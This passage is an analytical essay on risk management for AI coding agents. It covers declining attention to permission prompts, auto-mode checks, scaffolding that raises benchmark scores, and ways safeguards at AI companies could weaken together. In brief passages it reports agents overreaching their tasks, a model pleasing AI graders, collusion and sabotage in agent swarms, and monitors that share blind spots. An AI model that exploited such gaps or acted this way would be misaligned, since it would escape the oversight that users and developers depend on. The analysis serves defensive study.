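In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's posts earlier in the year gave 93%, but the difference is weak evidence of a trend without more detail about the samples. A high approval rate also does not prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive person would approve 97 of 100 requests if 97 were harmless. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval before starting work is more informative, since it suggests they were willing to refuse when they had something to consider.

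To test whether people were reading the prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

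In this study, human review added little as a second layer of defence alongside the automated check. Testers blocked only 6 commands that the check had allowed, while the check blocked 800 that a tester had approved. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the check alone.

The testers were not working on their own code, and somebody protecting an employer's database would probably check more carefully. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest to click. Even if the fall is real, it happened within a session, and fatigue over a few hours is different from drift over several months, though it may contribute to it.

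Evidence from outside the company also suggests that some users become less careful with permission requests over time. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, 20.6% said they approved requests by default, and 47.7% believed they read requests carefully. The researchers recruited largely through their own contacts and social media, and people may overstate their diligence, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for programmers in general.

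*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives a more favorable picture of human review. Yan asked 113 people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task. Some participants approved each action, some relied on automatic review by a model, and some wrote rules in advance. Compared with written rules, approving each action blocked 20.1 percentage points more of the excessive actions and automatic review blocked 14.5 points more, so people answering prompts did about as well as the model.

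The most likely reason for the contrast is how often something was wrong. In Yan's simulation, participants reviewed only 18 actions, more than a third of which were out of bounds, and had just practised on examples. The testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real use of a coding agent. Human review may work well when requests are few and often bad, but Claude Code relied on it for numerous requests that were nearly always harmless.

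### Allow-rules and the review interval

Users' settings also show how far practice had moved. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow-rule for the shell, the text interface through which people and programs give a computer commands. About 5% of users allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly the same because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Also, 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts bypassed, though some of those probably ran inside sealed environments, where bypassing prompts is reasonable.

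The company added that "that share is growing roughly 5 percentage points every 5 weeks", but "that share" could mean the 49.5% with any shell allow-rule or the 43% with a broad language rule.

With a measured rate, we can apply the earlier formula for how long an entry can be stale, *T + L − m/r*, to a real trend. Suppose a risk list names destructive commands as a hazard and relies on human review to control it, and the list's writers consider this acceptable until 60% of users have an allow-rule (an invented tolerance). If the share of users starts at 49.5%, the margin *m* is 10.5 points. At a rate *r* of one point a week, the assumption fails after 10.5 weeks. If revisions are instant, the entry can be stale for 52 − 10.5 = 41.5 weeks with yearly reviews, or 13 − 10.5 = 2.5 weeks with quarterly reviews.

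The table shows the longest stale period, in weeks, for both readings of the sentence, when revision is instant and when it takes 13 weeks.

| Share in June 2026 | Yearly review, instant revision | Yearly review, 13-week revision | Quarterly review, instant revision | Quarterly review, 13-week revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5% (any shell allow-rule) | 41.5 | 54.5 | 2.5 | 15.5 |
| 43% (broad language rule) | 35 | 48 | 0 | 9 |

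Quarterly reviews nearly solve the problem if revision is instant, but not if it takes three months. To leave 13 weeks for revision, a review trigger would have had to fire when the share reached 47%, and the share had already reached 49.5% by June.

Growth also can't stay linear for long. At one percentage point a week, every user would have an allow-rule in about a year, but 22.4% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they refuse blanket permission. If growth slowed steadily toward a ceiling of 75%, the share would still reach 60% after about 13.5 weeks, only three weeks later than with linear growth. If the ceiling were 58%, the share would never reach 60%.

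On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews actions instead of the user. Auto mode ignores the broadest allow-rules, so the number of users with such a rule became a much poorer guide to how many commands ran without review.

### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) offers an explanation of how a relaxed standard comes to seem acceptable. The book studies the space shuttle that broke up shortly after launch in 1986. After earlier flights, engineers had found damage to the booster rocket seals that the design did not allow for. Because those shuttles had returned safely, the engineers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. Cook and Rasmussen described a similar process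 in hospitals, where an organisation's working limit moves outward after it is crossed without harm, but Vaughan was mainly interested in how a group's shared judgement changes.

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI in an essay that the programmer Simon Willison discusses in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Rehberger points out that language models do not follow instructions reliably, especially when an attacker can slip text into what they read, yet companies let their output trigger consequential actions. Because nothing usually goes wrong, companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security", as he puts it, and reduce or skip human oversight.

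This fits the user who writes a broad allow-rule after months without trouble. It fits less well for the testers who approved a dangerous command. The shuttle engineers saw the damage, discussed it and decided it was tolerable, but many testers probably never took in what the prompt said. Habituation, the fading of attention to a repeated signal, is a simpler explanation for them. Most Claude Code users also don't belong to a single organisation with a shared culture. Rehberger's argument applies more directly to the companies that decide how much checking their products require.

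Normalization is dangerous only if the relaxed practice is less safe, and the evidence on that is thin. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that the user had allowed all actions without prompts in 80 of them, or 28%. But 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts bypassed, so if the two figures were comparable, auto-approval would be hardly more common among failures than in ordinary use. The figures come from different sources and cover different products, so they can't settle whether auto-approval is less safe, but they show why Dekker's objection to counting shortcuts only after accidents applies here too.

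### The case for the new arrangement

Defenders of the change can argue that approving one command at a time was never a good way to supervise an agent. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions in a typical session but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Programmers can also test the finished code and undo many mistakes. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% said they interrupt or redirect agents and 52.3% said they check the result at the end. On this view, users moved their attention to where it is most useful. Anthropic argued in February that good oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, and advised against rules requiring a person to approve every action.

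By May, Anthropic was less confident about relying on users interrupting the agent. It called this approach fallible too, because the user must be skilled and attentive enough to notice the agent going off course. That becomes harder as agents write more complicated commands and people run several agents at once.

The stronger argument is that the automated check reviews actions better than most people did. In auto mode, routine actions such as reading files go ahead, while riskier ones go to a second model, which sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower step examines them more carefully. If the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session,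 control returns to the user.

In March Anthropic reported that the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. In most of the misses, the check identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. Auto mode is a large improvement for somebody who has turned the prompts off, but the company said that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for somebody who carefully reviews every action.

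Data from real use agree with the tester study. Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among these flagged sessions, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

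The switch also made a working safeguard part of the easiest choice for most users. Before, the safer choice was to keep reading prompts, and users saved effort by avoiding them. Now the check is on by default, and the company has stopped charging most users for the extra computing it needs. Unlike a safety campaign, this arrangement works with the pressure to save effort.

Auto mode could still encourage people to supervise the agent even less. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Some users compensate, such as an engineer at the software company Gusto who goes back to checking each action by hand when working on live infrastructure. But this example comes from customer stories that Anthropic published to promote the feature, so it can't show how common such caution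 is. An attacker who finds a gap in a shared check can also use it against many users, a weakness that separate human reviewers don't have. By November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by default, and Anthropic's documentation still warned that it "does not guarantee safety".

Nearly all the figures in favour of the change come from Anthropic, which made it. The company sells Claude Code, controls the usage data, commissioned the tester study and published the results in its announcement of the new default. It also reported that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, so it has a commercial reason to prefer fewer prompts. The 13.6% catch rate reflects badly on the old default, but it is also Anthropic's strongest selling point for the new one. The survey by Salerno and colleagues independently supports the claim that attention declines.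 The claim that the automated check is much better than a person has less outside support, and Yan's experiment did not find such a difference under the conditions it tested.

### The hazard and the assumption

Deleted files, leaked passwords and hijacked agents were dangers when Claude Code asked permission for nearly every command, and they remained dangers when half its command-line users had an allow-rule. A risk list that named them would not have needed a new heading, but the assumption that a person reviews each action no longer held. The instruction about the doors on the *Herald of Free Enterprise* had become outdated in the same way.

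Drift explains the users' part fairly well. Many people made small changes at different times, each change saved effort, and the starting point was fixed because the prompts were on by default. Users measurably moved away from one safeguard, but that doesn't establish that the whole system moved toward an accident. The August switch was not drift, because it was a single decision by a company that had studied the risk. It may have moved the system back from the boundary.

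More frequent reviews would probably not have helped much, because Anthropic already knew about approval fatigue. It described the problem publicly in October 2025, in the post that introduced a sandbox to reduce the number of prompts. Auto mode followed as an option in March 2026 and became the default in August, ten months after that post. In the formula, most of the delay was *L*, the time needed to build and introduce a replacement, rather than *T*, the wait for a review. An entry written today would instead assume that the automated check catches most dangerous actions, and its owners would need to retest the check whenever the agent, the check or attackers' methods changed.

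## New scaffolding around an unchanged model

An agent can gain abilities while the model inside it stays the same. A language model only turns text into more text. The scaffolding around it, which developers usually call a harness, determines what input the model receives at each step, what information is kept between steps, which tools the model can use and how long it can run. A developer, customer or attacker can change this software without retraining the model.

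*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard scaffolding and 100% with scaffolding adapted to OpenAI's models. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5% on the equivalent setups. The setup also affects which model looks best, since Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% with the standard scaffolding, higher than both.

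### Two setups for one test

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions. The model sees a grid of coloured cells and a set of legal actions, and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model needs with the number needed by people new to the game. A score of 100% means that the model finished every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

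*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, describes the two setups and covers an earlier version of Astra. The standard setup gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and uses compaction, which condenses the older part of a long conversation to make room for more.

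ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup: score | Standard setup: cost | Adapted setup: score | Adapted setup: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
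| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

On the standard setup, going from low to maximum effort raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 45 points. On the adapted setup it made almost no difference, because the model was already near the top of the scale. Across both setups, the model's scores ranged from 17.5% to 99.9% with no change to its training. A reported score, or a claim that a model falls below some capability threshold, is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the setup and effort level.

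People can easily leave out the setup when they repeat a score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had used the 99.9% score to declare that artificial general intelligence had arrived, although ARC Prize had published both numbers on the day of the launch. ARC Prize now reports the two setups separately and labels each result.

### What the gap does not show about danger

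The 30-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's scores does not measure added danger. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize notes that they do not represent the complexity of the real world. Better memory helps a great deal in a game that the player must learn from scratch, but these scores do not show whether it would help less or more with breaking into a computer network.

The scores also don't measure what a model is inclined to do. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that GPT-6.2 Astra often goes beyond what the user asked for and is very good at pleasing an AI grader. A model could have these faults and still get a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

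The gap also does not reflect a change over time. OpenAI was already using retained reasoning and compaction in its own products by July 2026, so turning them on for a test did not give its customers a stronger agent. Anyone who had relied on the standard score alone would have misjudged the agent. A risk list can be stale on the day its owners write it if they test the model in a weaker setup than the one people use.

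### One model, three scores

The general point goes back at least to 2023. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Tom Davidson and colleagues argued that most of the techniques they reviewed helped as much as increasing training compute more than fivefold. Experiments in 2026 show such gains more directly because they keep the model fixed.

In July, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the scaffolding. After each move, the software threw away the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000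 characters, the software also began deleting the oldest part.

OpenAI kept the same model and games but retained the model's reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI reported only the combined effect on the score, so how much each change contributed is unclear. The company also had an obvious interest in a better score. But the explanation is mundane enough to be convincing, since a player who forgets the plan after every move will play badly.

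According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons between companies fair. That is a good reason to use one for a ranking. For a risk assessment, what somebody could get out of the model with some effort matters more, and the standard setup estimates that poorly.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Schema, scaffolding built by an outside team. Schema makes the model write down the rules of each game as a computer program. The model checks the program's predictions against what has happened so far, corrects the program, and uses it to plan the next moves. With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, with the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) as when it scored 13.3%.

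Part of that gain came from second attempts. Zeng and colleagues reran every game on which the model had scored below 80, this time at maximum reasoning effort, and kept the better result. The games are public, so they could also have refined the scaffolding on the same games used for scoring. The same scaffolding would therefore probably score below 95.35% on unseen games. These choices are still fairly realistic as a picture of misuse, because an attacker can also study the target beforehand, try again after a failure and keep whatever works.

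Tools can produce similar effects. When ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra a sandbox where it could run its own code, the model wrote programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find a route, then added separate programs to handle combat, predict patrols, and check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize saw no evidence that the model tried to escape the sandbox.

Building effective scaffolding doesn't require a large company. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, and run without internet access. The agent saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files, which it could consult after its working memory filled up and was reset. It scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics card. The score doesn't isolate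 the effect of scaffolding, because Frieder also compressed the model and retrained it for some entries. Frieder concludes that many choices contributed and none was decisive.

### Why small improvements can produce a jump

Long tasks magnify small gains in reliability. Suppose that an attack takes 20 steps and that an agent gets each step right 90% of the time. The whole attack then succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Now suppose new scaffolding lets the same model detect a failed step and retry it once. If the retry is as likely to succeed as the first try, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole attack succeeds about 82% of the time.

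Repeating the whole task has a similar effect. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 87%. A tester who ran the task ten times would probably see it fail every time, and might reasonably conclude that the model could not do it.

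Both calculations depend on conditions that often don't hold. Someone or something has to recognise a success, which is easy when the task is to open a locked system and hard when it is to write a business plan. The attempts must also be independent. If the model lacks knowledge the task requires, the hundredth attempt will fail for the same reason as the first. More attempts therefore reveal abilities that a model has but uses unreliably, but do much less to make up for abilities it lacks.

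### Teams of agents

Scaffolding can also connect many copies of a model. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions costing a total of $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build the Linux kernel.

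Anthropic later used much larger teams of agents to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that the agents used a platform called Prove2Me and finished in a little under two weeks. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, recounts that early attempts had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The platform solved this problem by keeping a shared graph that linked each statement to the smaller statements that would prove it, so an agent could look up which pieces were ready to work on.

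In a second experiment, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me and without a researcher directing them. They had ordinary programming tools and a shared database where they claimed tasks and left notes. One agent led and the other 999 helped. This was roughly nine times as fast as the first proof. The number of agents does not explain all of the speedup, because the second team also ran a newer model and started with 47 proved lemmas that Anthropic gave it from the first project.

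Whether such teams create new hazards or only enlarge old ones depends partly on what agents can do together that they couldn't do separately. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses evidence on both sides. Anthropic compared a coordinated swarm searching for software vulnerabilities with separate agents that each searched a different section of the code. The two approaches found about as many vulnerabilities for the same number of tokens, the units of text a model processes. This suggests that a team is mainly a way to use many tokens quickly. But when OpenAI agents carried out an attack, they used exploits that others had posted on a shared message board, and the Cooperative AI Foundation thinks they might have failed without them. Sharing probably matters most when all the agents need one agent's lucky find to take the next step, which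 is not the case when they divide up a search.

For hacking, a team of agents mostly increases a risk that lists already include. But collusion takes at least two parties, so a test of a single agent cannot reveal it, however good the agent's tools are and however long it runs. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with swarms of Claude agents, and warns that quirks that are harmless in one agent might compound across many. The experiments do not establish how often such problems occur in ordinary use, but a risk list without an entry for interactions between agents has a gap.

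Teams also strain what Anthropic calls "assumptions about the sufficiency of oversight at human speed", on which it says current institutions rest. The 1,000 agents produced about two billion tokens of output. If a token is three-quarters of a word and a person reads 250 words a minute, reading it all would take about 100,000 hours, or 50 working years. No person could have approved each step. Martin describes how Anthropic instead isolated each agent in a sandbox without internet access, automatically checked every command and file edit before it ran, and used a separate monitor to review the team's actions. Anthropic thus practised defence in depth, though the agents had only mathematics to do.

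### A boundary that moves while habits stay the same

New scaffolding can move the boundary of safe operation even when practice doesn't change, which Rasmussen's diagram represents poorly. A programmer may give an agent the same instructions and permissions on Monday as on Friday, though a weekend update now lets it remember more and retry failed steps. Nobody has taken a shortcut, but permissions that were harmless when the agent gave up after three errors may cause harm now that it can find a way around those errors.

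The change was also faster. The share of Claude Code users with an allow-rule grew by about a point a week, which gave an attentive company time to respond, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol gained 25 points when OpenAI changed two settings. A jump like that is the worst case in the earlier formula for how long an entry can be stale, and Cook and Rasmussen thought such jumps dangerous even well away from the boundary.

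Engineers built the scaffolding on purpose to make models more capable, and they often measured the result, so drift is mostly the wrong explanation for these gains.

Cost influences how quickly the stronger setups spread. In the runs with GPT-6 Astra, the adapted setup was cheaper at every level of effort. It was also about 3.7 times as fast overall and used 49% fewer tokens on the games that both setups solved. A company that chose its scaffolding only to reduce its bill would have ended up with the more capable agent. This cost pressure is a gradient in Rasmussen's sense, and it acts on thousands of customers who are not thinking about capability thresholds. Adoption may look more like drift even though the abilities arrive in jumps.

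As with the permission prompts, the list's headings can still apply after new scaffolding is added, but the finding that a certain model is not capable enough to need stronger safeguards goes stale. Assessing only new models does not catch this, because the model has not changed. Whether new scaffolding alone leads to a new assessment depends on the company's own rules.

### Testing with a safety margin

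Developers can test each model with the strongest scaffolding available, assume that somebody will improve on it, and require stronger safeguards before the measured ability reaches the threshold. If a model would be dangerous at a 50% success rate on some set of hacking tasks, the developer might act at 30%. That margin would allow for later improvements, so the list would remain correct without constant revision.

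The reply works well when a model fails badly in every setup testers try because it lacks knowledge that retrying can't supply. It also works when ability depends mainly on the token budget. If a swarm really finds no more vulnerabilities than separate agents with the same number of tokens, testers don't have to guess how future teams will organise themselves. They can give the existing agents ten or a hundred times the usual budget and see whether the results level off.

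Allowing for further improvement works less well when a gain comes from a new idea, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results give a rough test of this. In July 2026, a cautious assessor who knew that two settings had raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% might have allowed for another gain of the same size, to about 63%. With Schema, the model scored 95.35%. Some of the excess comes from the reruns and from working on public games, and the standard setup was an unusually weak starting point. But the assessor would still have had to foresee that making the model write each game as a program would help much more than fixing its memory.

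To set a safety margin, an assessor therefore has to predict the best scaffolding that anyone will build before the next assessment, how much they will spend running it, and how much it will help with dangerous tasks. Many people may be building such scaffolding. Faisal reports that 8,466 teams submitted 98,208 entries to the 2026 ARC competitions, for prizes of nearly $1 million. A company's test team, with a few weeks before a release, is unlikely to find everything that so many outsiders will find over a year. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes one such result, achieved with open-source scaffolding and Anthropic's Opus 5, for which it reports a previous score of 30.16%.

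Test scaffolding can also become outdated. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that scaffolding contains assumptions about what a model cannot do by itself, which can go stale as models improve. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early when it thought it was nearing its context limit, so Anthropic's engineers added resets to the scaffolding. A later model may not need the resets and could do worse with them. Testers who reuse last year's best scaffolding may therefore underestimate a newer model while believing they have been cautious.

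The margin a model needs depends a lot on who controls it. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for unusually capable setups, test them and restrict access if necessary, so its margin only has to last until it notices and responds. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back, so the margin has to cover every improvement in scaffolding for as long as people use the model. An entry for a model on the company's own servers could name the scaffolding and budget the testers used, and trigger a review when any public result beats theirs by a set amount. The same trigger would still give a warning for published weights, but the developer could do much less about it.

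## Coding agents inside AI companies

Companies that develop coding agents also use them on their own software. That software can include the code that trains and tests new models and monitors the agents, so an agent with write access may be able to change its own safeguards. Carlucci and colleagues analysed this arrangement in 2026. They count control as lost when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes to a company's code, infrastructure, testing or deployment in time to prevent serious harm. Under this definition, a company can lose control by reacting too slowly, even if every safeguard is still switched on.

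The way companies look for such hazards affects which ones end up on their risk lists. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) noted that AI developers' safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method of identifying hazards. Carlucci and colleagues tried three systematic methods from older industries.

### A company assembled from public documents

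They based their generic company on the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Anthropic's risk reports, an OpenAI account of how it monitors its coding agents, and laws such as California's SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. They made assumptions where these documents lacked information.

Carlucci and colleagues asked whether an AI company that uses coding agents could lose control despite having safeguards in place. The company they assumed restricts access to its most sensitive systems and runs at least some agents in sandboxes. AI monitors examine the agents' work and pass a small share of cases to human analysts. A person normally has to approve unusual commands, and another person reviews agent-written code before it enters the shared codebase.

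They decided against estimating probabilities because no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, which leaves no data for calculating a rate. They also rejected fault trees, diagrams that trace an accident back to failed parts, because a gradual loss of control may have no single failure to start from.

System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) checks a written plan for missing responsibilities. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from Leveson's work, looks for commands that are wrong, late or absent. In one STPA scenario, oversight staff correctly see that they must shut an agent down, but the company approves the shutdown too late to prevent the harm. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) deals with ordinary variation in how people and machines work, and is the closest of the three to Rasmussen's concerns.

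### How FRAM works

Erik Hollnagel, who invented FRAM, objected to Rasmussen's view of drift, arguing that variation usually helps people succeed. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) bases the method on that idea. It explains good and bad outcomes in much the same way: people rarely have exactly the time, tools and information that a plan assumes, so they make approximate adjustments, which are usually good enough. Occasionally several adjustments coincide and reinforce one another, which Hollnagel calls functional resonance, and the result is out of proportion to any one of them.

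An analyst first lists the functions, or things that have to be done, and describes how the result of each can vary. The analyst then looks for combinations of variations that could reinforce one another, and recommends ways to dampen the harmful ones or encourage the useful ones. Each function has up to six aspects: an input that starts it, an output, preconditions, resources, controls and time. Two functions are coupled when the output of one serves as one of the other five aspects of the next.

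ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations' aviation agency, illustrates this with making coffee. The powder has to be in the filter before anyone pours the water. If someone has put the filter in badly, the mistake has no effect until a later step, when the filter and the powder fall down. The coffee usually turns out fine because most people check the filter again before they pour, a small adjustment that isn't written down.

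Carlucci and colleagues describe their company with six functions.

| Function | Who or what performs it | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software with an agent | Developer | Instructions, approvals during the session, a finished change for review |
| Write and run code | Agent | Code, an explanation of the code, logs |
| Integrate changes | Automated tests, an AI reviewer and a human reviewer | The updated codebase |
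| Monitor the agents | AI monitors and human analysts | A risk score |
| Provide infrastructure | Platform engineers | Computing power, file and network access, logging |
| Set policies and permissions | Safety team, managers and security staff | The agent's standing instructions and permissions, review rules, alert thresholds, coding standards |

At integration, a reviewer has to combine the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, the review rules and the monitor's risk score into one decision to accept or reject the change. But the monitors examine sessions after they end, so the reviewer may accept the change before the score arrives. The policy function shapes all four of the operating functions above it, so if policy loosens, it loosens for the developer, the agent, the reviewer and the monitors at once.

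Carlucci and colleagues treat infrastructure and policy as fixed when they study a single coding task, but to study what happens over months, they had to let policy vary too. Anyone who assesses a model on a particular date also treats infrastructure and policy as fixed, which is reasonable on that date but less so six months later.

They also had to drop one of the method's usual assumptions, that technological functions are, in ICAO's words, "relatively stable" compared with human ones. A coding agent's output varies a great deal with context, as a person's does, and the agent works much faster.

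### Safeguards that weaken together

What Carlucci and colleagues call correlated control drift comes closest to Rasmussen's decaying layers of defence. Over weeks and months, exceptions to permissions accumulate, and staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem. Review requirements stay the same while agents submit more changes to the same number of reviewers, and analysts with a fixed budget have more sessions to check. Each decision is sensible on its own, but they all respond to the same pressures (productivity, alert fatigue and growing trust in the agent), so they all reduce the margin of control.

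The risk rises quickly when several safeguards weaken together. Suppose that three checks each miss one bad change in ten, and that their misses are independent. One bad change in 1,000 then gets past all three. If each check starts missing two in ten, 8 in 1,000 get through, although anyone watching a single check would only see its misses double. If the three checks also come to miss the same changes, 200 in 1,000 get through. Such overlap is plausible when the agent, the AI reviewer and the monitor are similar language models, because they may share blind spots.

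Carlucci and colleagues predict that the adjustments will be in the dangerous direction because they assume pressures that are Rasmussen's gradients under other names. FRAM alone does not imply this direction. Staff could also tighten controls after a scare, and in one of the STPA scenarios a controller overcorrects after an earlier incident.

Data from ordinary software companies are relevant to one part of the pattern, the growing load on reviewers. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. Half said each developer was submitting at least 25% more changes than before adopting AI tools, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those same agents had written. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so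 it had an interest in finding a shortage of reviewers.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides stronger evidence, though it only partly fits correlated drift. The study uses records of 300 million work events at 718 companies, and relies on differences in when the companies adopted AI tools. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. So the bottleneck is real, but reviewers seem to have responded by slowing down, whereas under correlated drift they would look less carefully. Slow reviews still delay work, and managers may later loosen the rules to speed them up. None of this establishes how reviewers behave at AI companies.

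### A new model behind old safeguards

A model swap discontinuity occurs when a company replaces the model inside its agent and the agent's behaviour changes overnight, while the monitoring is still calibrated to the old model. Carlucci and colleagues suggest this could happen when employees get a new model before it has finished testing or before anyone has updated the monitoring.

Swapping in a new model, like adding new scaffolding, moves the boundary of safe operation while practice stays the same. The swap is not drift, because somebody decides to make it on a particular day. The company can use that date to trigger a review, which makes a swap much easier to catch than gradual loosening. The trigger has to be the day employees first get the model. If a company reassesses its safeguards only for a public release, it may already have been using the model internally for weeks.

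Drift and model swaps can also make each other worse. Staff may remove an alert because it never caught anything while the old model was in use. A more capable model may then do exactly what the alert was there to detect. Removing the alert could have been the right decision for the old model, but nobody may have reconsidered it when the new one arrived.

The remaining two patterns concern independence. In codebase saturation, agents write code, tests and documentation that later agents use as context. If the agents share a bias, that bias gradually becomes part of the baseline the company uses to judge new code. In rationale-anchored review, the reviewer reads the agent's explanation before or alongside the code and ends up confirming what the agent said it meant to do. Carlucci and colleagues note that this can affect even a careful reviewer with plenty of time, so reducing the workload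 would not remove the problem.

### How well founded the patterns are

No operational data support any of the four patterns. Carlucci and colleagues say they have not confirmed that the patterns occur in practice, and they do not rank them by likelihood or severity. To observe correlated drift, they would have needed records over time that only the companies have.

Relying on public documents is a particular problem for FRAM. Hollnagel intended the method for "work-as-done", what people actually do, as opposed to "work-as-imagined", what managers and designers think people do. Public documents mostly describe work-as-imagined. ICAO lists the need for detailed information about a system among FRAM's limitations and considers the method better suited to systems already in operation. AI companies have such systems, but outsiders cannot observe them in operation.

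The results also depend on who does the analysis. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, which applied FRAM to medicine infusions at a veterinary hospital, describes the method as interpretive and warns that its flexibility makes it subjective. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts with the same documents would plausibly find different hazards. They also used a language model to help identify the couplings and suggest candidate patterns, and acknowledge that this may have skewed which ones they considered. In their favour, they reported two candidates they rejected, one because it was unrealistic given the company's safeguards and the other because it was a matter of ordinary software quality.

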